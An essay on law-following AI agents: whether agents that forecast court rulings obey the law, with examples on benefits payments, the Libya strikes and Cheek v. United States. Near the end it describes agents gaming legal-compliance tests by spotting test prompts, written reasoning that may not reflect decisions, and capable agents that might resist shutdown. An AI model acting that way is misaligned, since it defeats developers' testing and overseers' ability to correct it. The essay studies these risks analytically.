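When a judge departs from precedent, the ruling may be a mistake, or it may avoid an injustice that lawmakers and earlier judges didn't foresee. Hart's view that a final ruling can still misstate the law allows for such mistakes, but it provides no way to identify which departures are mistaken.

Some of the judges in the car-accident experiment clearly misread the law. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions that the researchers counted as wrong, judges treated the two people as living in different states because one had moved after the accident, although the standard depends on where they lived when it happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers, while GPT-5 avoided it. The judges' mistake seems more likely to have been a slip made under time pressure, though a realist could suspect that some judges used it to reach a result they wanted.

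Other departures may have been deliberate. Only 31% of the judges applied the law with the $250,000 limit, although the researchers thought it applied in 46% of their cases. Two Wyoming judges avoided the limit by relying on a public policy exception, perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her award. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such limits, and the Kansas Supreme Court rejected its state's limit in 2019, a year or two after the experiment. Dislike of the limit can't explain every departure, since 9 of the 25 South Dakota judges who should have allowed full damages applied the limit anyway.

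Posner compares the models to the law students, whose decisions in the war-crimes appeal were closest to theirs. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that if the model was a better judge than the professionals, the students must have been too, which they find implausible. But students could lack the experience to run a trial and still be better than judges at setting aside a defendant's later good works when deciding whether he had committed a crime.

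Experience is a better defence of judges when rules produce bad results. Justice William Brennan thought that sensitivity to one's own emotional responses was a "desirable part of the judicial process", as The Volokh Conspiracy recounts. Posner and Saran similarly argue that judges who are willing to depart from rules can prevent absurd outcomes and preserve public confidence. They also describe opposing evidence from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who studied pretrial release decisions by New York judges. The law told the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. In this case, following the law more closely by using a model that predicted that risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime.

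If a judge's departure from precedent is a mistake, an AI agent shouldn't copy it just because it can predict it. The prediction would still help the agency estimate its chances in court, but it would not be a reason to think the law permits the act. Copying such mistakes would also spread them from the few cases that judges hear to the many that the agency handles.

If the departure is good judgment, the agent has more reason to take notice. But the agent can learn from a forecast only that a departure is likely, and the judge may not give the real reason for it in the opinion. The agent would have to decide whether the expected ruling was wise or merely biased, which requires the kind of moral judgment that many designers hoped to avoid by relying on courts. Suppose the law required the agency to stop a payment to a dying man, and judges usually found a way to excuse him. Because of this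 pattern, an agent could leave the payment in place for now and refer the case to an official, without claiming a judge's power to make exceptions. Posner would also leave close decisions to people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

The South Dakota cases allow a third answer, since a standard may permit either result. If it does, neither the judge who chose Kansas nor the model that chose Nebraska was wrong, and a forecast can help the agent choose between readings that the law leaves open. Wyoming's rule and the precedent in the benefits example leave much less room for this. Following the judges' sympathies in the benefits example would take money from a sick woman, so even someone who thinks judges should soften harsh rules would have little reason to want the agent to do so.

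## Questions no court will decide, and how widespread prediction could change the law

An agent can predict a court's ruling only if some court could rule on the question. Many of the rules that bind a government never come before a judge, yet supporters of law-following AI most want agents to obey the law in government. O'Keefe and colleagues call this perhaps the most important practical limitation of prediction.

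### Rules that bind a government but never reach a judge

US federal courts hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, which roughly means that the act injured that person in particular. If a president spends money that Congress never approved, every taxpayer is slightly worse off, but usually no taxpayer can sue. Courts also decline some disputes, often about war or foreign relations, as "political questions" for the president and Congress to settle. Some government acts are secret, so the people they harm don't know they have a reason to sue. Often people could sue but don't, like 98% of the claimants in the benefits example.

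An agent that predicts rulings can handle disputes in which people choose not to sue, because it predicts what a court would do if the case were heard. It has more difficulty with disputes that no court would hear.

In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) answers many of these questions. It advises the president and federal agencies, and officials treat its advice as binding. Its *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) tells OLC lawyers that where courts are unlikely to resolve an issue, their advice "may effectively be the final word". Trevor Morrison, a law professor who once worked at OLC, studied all 1,191 of its publicly available opinions from 1977 to early 2010. Columbia Law School's *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010) quotes his conclusion that many of the issues are "unlikely ever to come before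 a court in justiciable form", meaning a form a court can decide.

It is unclear how many of these questions courts will never decide. Mittal (2015), in *OLC's Day in Court*, points out that scholars have assumed courts won't decide them, without testing that assumption. She adds that the Supreme Court narrowed the political question doctrine in 2012, so judges may hear more such disputes in future.

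The American air strikes on Libya in 2011 raised such a question. A 1973 statute, the War Powers Resolution, requires the president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" after sixty days unless Congress authorises them to stay. Goldsmith (2018), in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the “Best View”*, recounts that as the deadline approached, the Pentagon's top lawyer implied that the strikes could not lawfully continue, and the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel appeared to agree. President Obama continued them anyway. Lawyers at the White House and the State Department had argued that the strikes were not "hostilities" because they were limited and posed little danger to American troops. Ten members of Congress sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, without deciding what "hostilities" meant.

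Suppose an AI agent had been scheduling the American strikes and had to decide whether they were lawful on day 61. The most accurate forecast would have been that a court would dismiss any lawsuit and leave the strikes in place. If the agent's training data recorded dismissals as wins for the government, the agent would have learned to treat an act as lawful when nobody can challenge it. *Toward Restoring Rule-of-Law Norms* argues that the lack of a ruling against a president is "far from a vindication". The European human rights data had a similar defect, because it labelled inadmissible complaints as non-violations. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt warns that people who build legal technology tend to overlook the judgments needed to turn law into data. Whether to count a dismissal as a win is one of those judgments.

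### What a court would say if it could hear the case

A designer could tell the agent to ignore standing and secrecy and forecast how a court would rule on the merits. That question is meaningful, but it is hard to find rulings to train the forecast on or check it against.

The agent could learn from court decisions on related questions, such as what "hostilities" means in other statutes. In an earlier version of its memo, the Office of Legal Counsel told its lawyers to treat such decisions as persuasive when courts were unlikely to rule on the issue itself. But those decisions come from disputes that judges were willing to hear, and judges might reason differently about a war in progress.

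The office's own opinions are more directly relevant, but an agent trained on them would learn to predict the president's lawyers. Under the 2010 memo, those lawyers should give great weight to the office's past opinions, and their analysis may reflect their job of helping the president achieve lawful goals. Morrison (2011) acknowledges a "generally pro-executive tenor" in the opinions. The published opinions are also a skewed sample, because the office withholds classified opinions and may withhold one that led an agency to drop an illegal plan. A model trained on the rest would therefore have too few examples of refusals and almost no information about secret programmes. An agent that treated these opinions as the law would also be using Llewellyn's wider definition of law, which includes the practice of officials.

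Courts provide few chances to check such forecasts. The office had published more than a thousand opinions since 1934, but Mittal lists only 20 Supreme Court opinions, including dissents, that cite its work. We can't tell from most of those citations whether the office was right. *NLRB v. Noel Canning* is an exception. In 2012 the office advised that the president could make temporary appointments while the Senate was holding very short sessions without doing business. Two years later, all nine justices held the appointments invalid. A few cases like this aren't enough to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, and they cover only questions that reached a court.

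A developer could create better data by asking a panel of retired judges with security clearances to decide past questions from full written arguments, without telling them what the office had advised. Researchers could then score forecasts against the judges' answers. But the war-crimes experiment suggests that these answers might depend on irrelevant details. The panel would also lack a court's authority, which was a main reason to defer to predicted rulings.

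If a model predicted rulings well on litigated questions, that would still be some reason to trust it on unlitigated ones. Doctrinal reasoning also has difficulties here. Goldsmith, who once headed the office, notes that lawyers seeking the "best view" of the law disagree about which sources count. In 2005 the office told its lawyers to focus on the constitution's original meaning, while its 2010 memo allowed a wider range of sources. But a doctrinal agent could at least explain why bombing that kills enemy soldiers is or isn't "hostilities", and a lawyer could check the explanation without waiting for a ruling.

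Neither method determines whose interpretation prevails when the agent and the president disagree. The president can adopt legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to refuse to follow them. In the Libya example, an agent that accepted the view of most of the senior lawyers would have stopped scheduling air strikes after the sixty days, while one that deferred to the president would have continued.

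### How forecasts could reduce the supply of rulings

A forecast of a court's ruling can change the outcome it predicts. In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) worry that judicial forecasting would become an "engine of influence", because lawyers might drop cases forecast to lose and overloaded courts might use forecasts to decide which cases to hear first. Their article is a critique of Aletras and colleagues' study of the European Court of Human Rights, and it doesn't measure how forecasts affect lawyers' or courts' behaviour.

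AI agents could strengthen this influence by acting on forecasts in far more cases. Take the claimants who were caring for a sick child, and who were 85% likely to lose because several trial courts had already rejected that excuse. Suppose that agencies stop 1,000 such payments a year, 2% of the claimants sue, and one lawsuit in ten reaches an appellate court. That makes 20 lawsuits and two appeals a year. Widespread forecasting could then affect the law in four steps:

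1. Agencies' agents stop the payments, and agents advising claimants tell them that they have only a 15% chance in court. This is conjecture about AI agents, although people have long acted on lawyers' forecasts.
2. Fewer claimants sue. If nine in ten of those who would have sued accept the advice, lawsuits fall from 20 a year to two. This is also conjecture, and the size of the drop is invented.
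3. The appellate court has fewer chances to correct the trial courts. If the share of appeals stays the same, it hears one case every five years instead of two a year.
4. The next model has few new rulings to learn from. Researchers have observed part of this step, since the Groningen classifier became less accurate when it had only older European cases to learn from. Nobody had discouraged lawsuits there, so the result shows only that old data can make forecasts worse.

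A model's overly pessimistic forecasts are likely to last longer than its overly optimistic ones. Suppose a claim is worth $10,000 and a trial costs the plaintiff $2,000. If the model forecasts a 15% chance of winning, she expects to lose $500 by suing, so she gives up. If her true chance is 25%, suing would have gained her $500 on average, but no ruling will reveal the mistake. When a forecast is too optimistic, people sue and lose, and the next model can be trained on those rulings.

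Shared forecasts can also keep cases from reaching a ruling. The selection effect implies that parties go to trial mainly when they disagree about who will win, so two sides that trust the same forecast should usually settle. Settling saves them money but sets no precedent for anyone else.

Some of the most important lawsuits looked hopeless at first. In the 1930s, a good forecaster would have given a challenge to segregated American schools almost no chance, because the Supreme Court had upheld segregation in 1896. The Court changed course in 1954 only because people kept suing. An AI agent could help with such lawsuits without breaking any law, but some rules are hard to challenge without first breaking them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. Kolt adds that if AI systems punished every violation immediately, people might face penalties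 before a court could hear their challenge.

Forecasts could also increase the number of lawsuits because, as Pasquale and Cashwell acknowledge, people may sue more often when they are predicted to win. A claimant who can't afford a lawyer might learn from a free forecast that she has a strong case. Since so few claimants sue now, the added lawsuits could outnumber the ones that others drop, but nobody knows whether they would. An agency could guard against a shortage of rulings by sending a random 2% of its refusals to a judge and paying the claimants' costs. In the sick-child example, that would produce 20 new rulings a year regardless of the forecasts.

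### Changes in what courts value

Forecasts might also change how judges decide the cases that remain. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretion and moral judgment, from "codified justice", which favours standard answers. They expect AI judges to encourage a shift towards codified justice, which would make AI judges look more suitable because people would place more value on uniformity. Agents that only predict rulings might have a similar but weaker effect. For example, a rule that allows for a "good reason" lets a judge consider a sick child, a flood or a death in the family. If thousands of agents take the phrase to mean only the claimant's own illness, officials and judges may begin to treat that narrower reading as the rule.

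Re and Solow-Niederman are making a prediction, but researchers have observed data on past decisions changing later ones. Rothschild-Elyassi's *The Datafication of Law* describes how analyses of US federal sentences transformed sentencing from the mid-1980s. The effect of the data is hard to isolate because a new federal commission also issued sentencing guidelines in that period, and for years judges had to follow them. The episode is also weak evidence about whether forecasts would discourage lawsuits.

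Irrelevant patterns could enter the same cycle. Pasquale and Cashwell point out that the group of words that best predicted the outcome of private and family life cases in the European study included "son" and "russian". The court has not adopted that model, but if it used such a model to choose urgent cases, it might hear complaints about sons before complaints about daughters. The next dataset would then contain more rulings about sons.

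### When one ruling redirects every agent

A shortage of rulings would slow legal change, but agents that all respond to the same ruling could make it very abrupt. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge changing how every law-following AI interprets a law. As agents do more important work, people would have more reason to pressure that judge. Even if every judge acted in good faith, one judge's mistake or unusual philosophy would have much wider effects than it does now.

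Limits on judges' orders may not prevent this. In 2025 the US Supreme Court restricted trial judges' power to issue orders that protect people outside the case. But an agent that predicts rulings might change its behaviour without any order, because the ruling is new evidence of what other courts will do. A fixed threshold makes the problem worse. If agents act only when the chance that a court would uphold an act is above 50%, a ruling that lowers the forecast from 52% to 48% will stop all of them at once. Human officials would probably disagree about such a small change. Agents that reason from doctrine could also change together, but they would first have to find the judge's argument convincing, since one trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

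O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing these agents should go first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. The United States already uses three-judge panels for some election cases. If one judge in ten holds an unusual view of a statute, a single judge chosen at random would hold that view 10% of the time, but at least two of three would hold it only 2.8% of the time. Random selection would also stop parties from choosing a sympathetic judge. But the panel's ruling would still change how every agent behaves, and higher courts could not compare how different courts had handled the question.

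A party that is often in court could also influence which rulings agents learn from. A benefits agency that expected to lose an appeal could pay the claimant in full and fight only the cases it expected to win. The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this advantage of frequent litigants in 1974. Agents that learned only from the remaining judgments would overestimate how much the law favours the agency.

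### France's ban on profiling judges

Article 33 of a French justice reform law, passed in March 2019, made it an offence to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. The maximum penalty was five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban the same month. It accepted that profiling could lead to pressure on judges, or to people choosing courts strategically in ways that would distort the justice system.

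The text allowed an agent to use statutes, facts and earlier rulings to forecast what French courts in general would decide, but not to use a named judge's record. Stiglitz's forecaster predicts how each Supreme Court justice will vote, so a French version would almost certainly be illegal. The ban therefore enforces part of constrained prediction. It does not prevent the shortage of new rulings, because a forecast that names no judge can still persuade a claimant not to sue.

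### Doctrinal agents that make the same mistake

Even if agents reasoned from doctrine instead of predicting rulings, most would probably still run on a few models, so they would not be independent of one another. Kolt calls this risk a "legal monoculture". Suppose 100 agencies use agents that each have a 10% chance of misreading a new statute. If their errors are independent, about ten agencies will get it wrong, and the disagreement will alert officials to a problem. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer, there is a 10% chance that all 100 are wrong and a 90% chance that none are. The average number of errors is the same, but there is no disagreement to alert officials when the model is wrong.

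The evidence on how closely models agree is mixed. In a study by Raina and colleagues, the three models that rated legal reasoning agreed with each other more than the students did, but Choi found that models often disagree about legal questions. Kolt's warning about populations of agents is still conjecture.

Having several developers would probably help doctrinal agents more than forecasting agents. One developer could choose a textualist method and another a purposivist one, so their agents would sometimes disagree. Forecasting agents from different developers would still learn from the same rulings and try to predict the same courts. If those rulings were misleading, most of the forecasting agents would probably be wrong in the same direction.

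Whether a court corrects a doctrinal mistake that all the agents share depends on whom the mistake harms. If the agents wrongly stop a payment, thousands of people have a reason to sue, and one appellate ruling could correct all the agents at once. But if they wrongly keep paying, the claimants have no reason to complain and taxpayers usually have no standing, so the mistake could last until an auditor or the legislature noticed it.

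## Does acting on forecasts count as following the law?

Suppose an agent forecasts rulings so well that it never does anything a court would condemn. People could still disagree about whether it follows the law, because "following" can mean doing what the law requires or doing it because the law requires it.

### Conformity and compliance

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called the two meanings conformity and compliance. A person conforms to a reason by doing what it calls for, whatever the motive, and complies with it by acting for that reason. *The Methods of Normativity* (Hass 2017) gives the example of a driver who stops at a red light because her passenger asks her to. She complies with the passenger's wish but merely conforms to the law. She would comply with the law if she stopped because the law required it.

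In a 1990 postscript to his book *Practical Reason and Norms*, Raz asked whether anything is wrong with mere conformity. He wrote that if conformity is enough, reasons guide people only as the Michelin guide to Paris does, which a visitor may use or ignore. He concluded that reasons are normally "merely reasons to conform". It is less clear whether he thought the same of binding legal rules. Hass argues that Raz's theory requires compliance with such rules, because Raz wanted a legal rule to be a reason separate from the reasons people already had for doing what it says. Hass also mentions a simpler view, which he credits to Dan Goldstick, that a rule requires compliance but conformity is enough to satisfy it.

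### The case that conformity is enough

The simpler view fits most everyday law. A baker who delivers a hundred loaves only because he fears a lawsuit has still performed his contract, and as Hass notes, nobody could sue him over his motive. Similarly, a benefits claimant can pay her rent whether the agent kept paying her out of respect for the statute or because it calculated that stopping would cost too much.

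Obeying the law for its own sake sometimes seems to be the wrong motive. Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, writes that he would feel insulted by the suggestion that he refrained from murder because he recognised a duty to obey the law. Decent people have better reasons not to kill, and in Raz's deliberately simplified picture, the law against murder gives people who ignore those reasons a selfish reason to behave. The law can therefore do much of its good without anyone obeying it for its own sake. Raz's example suggests a limit to law-following AI, since an agent whose only objection to killing was a statute would lose that objection if the legislature repealed it.

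Raz accepts that the law sometimes changes what people ought to do. He imagines countryside that visitors have ruined with barbecues, where one person's restraint would make no difference. If the government then bans barbecues outside a few places, Raz thinks he has a duty to obey, because the ban might reverse the damage. Benefits law contains many rules of this kind. Before the statute set a deadline, no moral principle required anyone to report a new job within ten days rather than fifteen, so an agent can't work out the deadline from good values alone.

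An agent could still meet that deadline from some other motive, but such conformity lasts only while the motive favors doing what the law requires. The driver who stops at a red light because of her passenger may run it when the passenger falls asleep. This is the main practical argument for wanting compliance from an AI agent rather than conformity alone. Its developer can't foresee every situation, and the agent's reason for acting is the best guide to what it will do in the unforeseen ones.

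### Good faith and Cheek v. United States

Some legal rules depend on what a person believed or intended. American contract law, for example, includes a duty of good faith and fair dealing. Company directors also have a duty of good faith, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that directors breach it if they intentionally cause the company to break the law.

In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what good faith means for people who don't pay their taxes. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing federal tax returns after 1979. By mid-1980 he was claiming 60 withholding allowances, which reduced the tax his employer took from his pay. He had attended seminars run by a group that considered the tax system unconstitutional, and he testified that he sincerely thought he was acting lawfully. He believed, among other things, that wages are not income.

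Prosecutors had to prove that Cheek broke the law "willfully", which the Supreme Court defined as the "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty". The trial judge had told the jury that only a reasonable misunderstanding could excuse him. The Court disagreed and sent the case back, holding that a person who honestly misreads the tax code doesn't know of the duty, however unreasonable the misreading. *Simkanin v. United States*, a later U.S. Department of Justice brief, describes this as an exception to the general rule that ignorance of the law is no defence. The Court made the exception because tax law is complex.

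The Court did not excuse Cheek's belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional. Someone who believes that has understood the law and rejected it, and Cheek could have paid the tax and sued for a refund. The jury could also consider whether he knew that courts had rejected his view of wages. Judges had dismissed such arguments in at least four civil cases he took part in, and a lawyer had warned him about the wages argument.

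*Cheek* gives less support to the demand for compliance than it first seems to. The Court cared about Cheek's beliefs because he hadn't paid his taxes. If he had paid in full only because he feared prison, nobody would have prosecuted him for his motive. Good faith here excuses some people who break the law, but people who do what the law requires don't need to show it.

The case is more useful for thinking about agents that break the law. An agent that gives the wages argument almost no chance in court could hardly claim to have misunderstood the tax code, because its forecast would be evidence to the contrary. The ruling-predicting agent in the benefits example is in a stranger position, because it can see that precedent forbids stopping the payment but does so because the current judges will probably allow it.

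A follower of Holmes could reply that this agent honestly believes the act is lawful, since Holmes defined the law as whatever the judges will do. The reply isn't absurd, because *Cheek* allows even an unreasonable belief to excuse a tax offence. But the agent's belief rests on a theory that the statute and precedent don't settle whether the act is lawful, rather than on a misreading of them. That is closer to the belief that the tax laws are unconstitutional, which the Court refused to accept as an excuse. This is only an analogy, because *Cheek* concerns tax crimes and doesn't govern benefits agencies.

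### What officials owe the people they act on

Officials have a stronger duty to follow the law than private citizens do. O'Keefe and colleagues write that treating the law as a mere system of incentives is "repugnant to the proper role of government agents", who swear to carry out their duties faithfully. Their criticism is directed at AI henchmen, and it largely doesn't apply to an agent that predicts rulings, because that agent ignores the chance of punishment.

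Government officials act legitimately only when they use powers the law gives them and stay within the limits of those powers. A private company that wants to try a new kind of contract may need to know only that a court would probably uphold it, but a benefits official who stops a payment has to identify a legal power to do so. The statute might supply that power. A forecast that a court is 65% likely to uphold the decision can't, because it shows only that the judges probably wouldn't interfere.

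### Whether an AI can hold the internal point of view

To comply with a rule in Raz's sense, an agent has to treat it as a reason for acting, which is close to what Hart meant by the internal point of view. *H.L.A. Hart's Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials* argues that computers can't take this point of view because it requires a self-critical attitude, and they are incapable of self-reflection. Schieman argues more cautiously that soldiers who understand that the law binds them have achieved something morally important, even if they make poor use of it. In Schieman's view, present machines haven't achieved this, but future ones might.

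A language model can already compare its earlier decision with a rule, describe the decision as a mistake and correct it. Whether this counts as self-reflection depends on questions about minds that philosophers have not settled.

O'Keefe and colleagues avoid those questions by asking only that an agent act like someone who accepts the law as binding. They add that many legally relevant mental states may consist largely of dispositions. An intention, for example, is arguably a disposition to do what furthers some goal and to avoid what would frustrate it. Developers already train dispositions into their models, and a model could have a disposition without having feelings.

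They also suggest attributing mental states in whichever way best protects society, whether or not it is metaphysically true. The law already attributes states of mind to companies, despite philosophical objections. A court might say that an agent "knows" whatever its prompt contains, and infer its intentions from its instructions, training and behaviour.

Legal scholars and computer scientists discussed the same problem at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the proceedings that half the participants thought a person's mental state is whatever that person actually experiences, and half thought it is whatever best explains the person's behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred some version of the second view, although many doubted that anyone should attribute mental states to AI at all.

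Hass also doubts that people can comply in Raz's sense, which he takes to mean isolating one reason from all the others and acting on it alone. Drawing on the philosophy of art and cognitive neuroscience, he argues that human minds don't work this way. A driver may stop at a red light out of respect for the law, concern for her passenger and habit, all at once. If Hass is right, it would be unfair to demand pure compliance from an AI agent. It would be more reasonable to ask that the legal reason be enough to make the agent do what the law requires, even without its other motives. A developer can test for that without first settling what the agent is.

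### Four agents and three changes

For the benefits example, the developer should start this test from the version in which every claimant sues. In the original version, where only 2% sue, the penalty-minimising agent already stops the payment, so removing the remaining lawsuits would not change its decision and the developer would learn nothing. When every claimant sues, stopping the payment still saves $1,000 and a lost case still costs $6,000. The chance that a court would uphold the agency is 65%, or 30% without the judges' sympathies.

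The developer then changes one fact at a time, returning to the starting point before each change:

- New judges without those sympathies replace the current ones, so the agency's chance of winning falls to 30%.
- Claimants stop suing, although the courts would still hear them if they did.
- A higher court overrules the precedent and reads the statute in the agency's favour, so a claimant's chance of winning falls to 5%.

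| Agent | Starting point | New judges | Nobody sues | Precedent overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty-minimising | Pays | Still pays | Now stops | Now stops |
| Ruling-predicting | Stops | Now pays | Still stops | Still stops |
| Constrained predicting | Pays | Still pays | Still pays | Now stops |
| Doctrinal | Pays | Still pays | Still pays | Now stops |

The penalty-minimising agent responds to expected cost, so it stops the payment when the lawsuits end and the cost of stopping falls from $2,100 to nothing, although the law is the same. It also stops after the precedent is gone, but only because the expected cost has fallen to $300. The test with new judges doesn't expose this agent, because those judges make stopping more expensive. If the new judges favoured the agency even more than the old ones did, and left claimants a 10% chance of winning, the expected cost would be $600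 and the agent would stop. A developer therefore needs to test changes that raise the expected cost as well as changes that lower it.

The ruling-predicting agent passes the test about lawsuits but changes its conduct when the judges change, even though no statute or precedent has changed. It conforms to the precedent under the new judges but would stop the payment again if the old judges came back. It is also the only agent whose conduct stays the same when the higher court changes the law. It stops the payment both before that ruling, when doing so is forbidden, and after it, when doing so is permitted.

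The constrained predictor and the doctrinal agent both change their conduct only when the law changes, so these three tests can't distinguish them. The two differ in the sick-child case, where the constrained predictor defers to trial-court opinions even if it thinks they are mistaken.

These results suggest that acting on a forecast can count as following the law when statutes and precedents leave a question open, but not when they clearly answer it. A driver abroad who can't read the road signs might keep pace with local traffic because she wants to obey the speed limit, using the other cars as evidence of what the limit is. An agent that uses a forecast on an open legal question is doing much the same. If the driver then passes a sign she can read, showing a limit of 50, and stays at 70 because everyone else does, she has stopped following the limit. So has the agent that stops the payment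 against a clear precedent stopped following the law.

### Agents that learn to pass the tests

An agent could game the tests in the table in the way Kolt warns about. If trained to pass them, it might learn to ignore the judges' sympathies only when a case looks like a test, and it could easily recognise a test from a prompt stating that nobody will ever sue.

A developer could make the tests harder for the agent to spot by using ordinary cases. If an agency's agent became stricter in the month after a judge sympathetic to the agency took office, or was stricter in towns where claimants rarely sue, that would be evidence that it responds to the risk of being sued or losing in court. The developer would need to compare similar claims, since claimants in those towns might differ in other ways.

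The agent's written reasoning can also help, although O'Keefe and colleagues caution that it may not reflect how a model reached its answer. A log line such as "the local judges favour the agency, so we can stop" would be strong evidence against the agent, while its absence would be much weaker evidence in the agent's favour.

Testing how an agent behaves can't prove that it regards the law as binding. This may not matter much to a benefits agency, which can keep checking the agent's decisions and correcting mistakes. It matters more for the very capable agents that Kolt has in mind, which people might be unable to shut down. Developers couldn't stage the most dangerous situations in advance, so a good record in ordinary cases would be less reassuring.

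### What a forecast leaves unexplained

Even an agent that passed every test would have to explain its decisions. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues treat an agent's rationale as critical both for deciding who is liable and for letting people contest what the agent did. Suppose the claimant who had pneumonia receives a letter saying that the agency has stopped her payment because there is a 65% chance that a court would uphold the decision. That may help her decide whether to sue, but she wouldn't learn from it what she did wrong or what evidence could change the result.

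She could argue that the forecast is badly calibrated, but she would need data from many other cases to show it. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast wouldn't show that the agency was right. The letter wouldn't help a judge hearing her appeal either, because a judge can't uphold a decision on the ground that judges will probably uphold it. If the letter's reason were instead that her illness wasn't serious enough to excuse the delay, she could send her hospital records, and the judge could decide whether they refuted it.

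At the workshop, the computer scientist Katie Atkinson presented one way of giving such explanations, the argument graph. It represents the arguments in a case as separate points and shows which conclusions each point supports or undermines. Researchers have built such graphs for trade secrets, the ownership of wild animals and the right to a fair trial under the European Convention. In the benefits case, a graph could set out the steps of the doctrinal agent's argument from the statute and the precedent. Researchers are now trying to combine these graphs with language models, which can read ordinary case files but don't reliably show their reasoning.

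### Reasons written to accompany a forecast

A developer might try to solve this problem by having a language model write legal reasons for whatever the forecast recommends. In the benefits example, the model could write that the precedent doesn't protect this claimant because she had her phone with her in hospital.

This would be better than a bare percentage. The claimant could reply that the appellate court has already rejected a very similar argument, and the court hearing her case could reject the agency's reason. Other claimants could also hold the agency to the position it had taken. Human officials and judges sometimes decide first and look for reasons afterwards, and the reasons they publish still serve these purposes.

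But the written reason would not influence the agent's decision. If the claimant refuted it, the forecast would still be 65%, and the model could write another reason. A developer can check for this by giving the agent a conclusive rebuttal of its stated reason and seeing whether the decision changes. Reading the explanation isn't enough, as the judges' opinions in the war-crimes experiment showed.

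A constrained predictor can give more honest reasons, because it bases its forecast on considerations that a lawyer could raise in court. In the sick-child case, it could cite the trial-court opinions that led it to stop the payment, and the claimant could argue that those courts were mistaken. If the agent agreed with her, its letter would still be awkward, because it would have to explain that the agency thinks the statute entitles her to the money but expects the courts to disagree. She might reasonably ask why the agency doesn't pay her and let the courts correct it, although if it did pay, probably nobody would bring the question to court.

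The developer could require a legal argument as well as a forecast. The agent would stop a payment only if it could write a legal argument for stopping it that still held up after a second model, arguing for the claimant, had criticized it. In the benefits example, the precedent should rule out the argument about the phone, so the agent would keep paying despite the 65% forecast. This would give the claimant some protection from the judges' sympathies. But a person or model would have to distinguish sound legal arguments from merely fluent ones, so the agent would need the doctrinal judgment that forecasting was supposed to make unnecessary.
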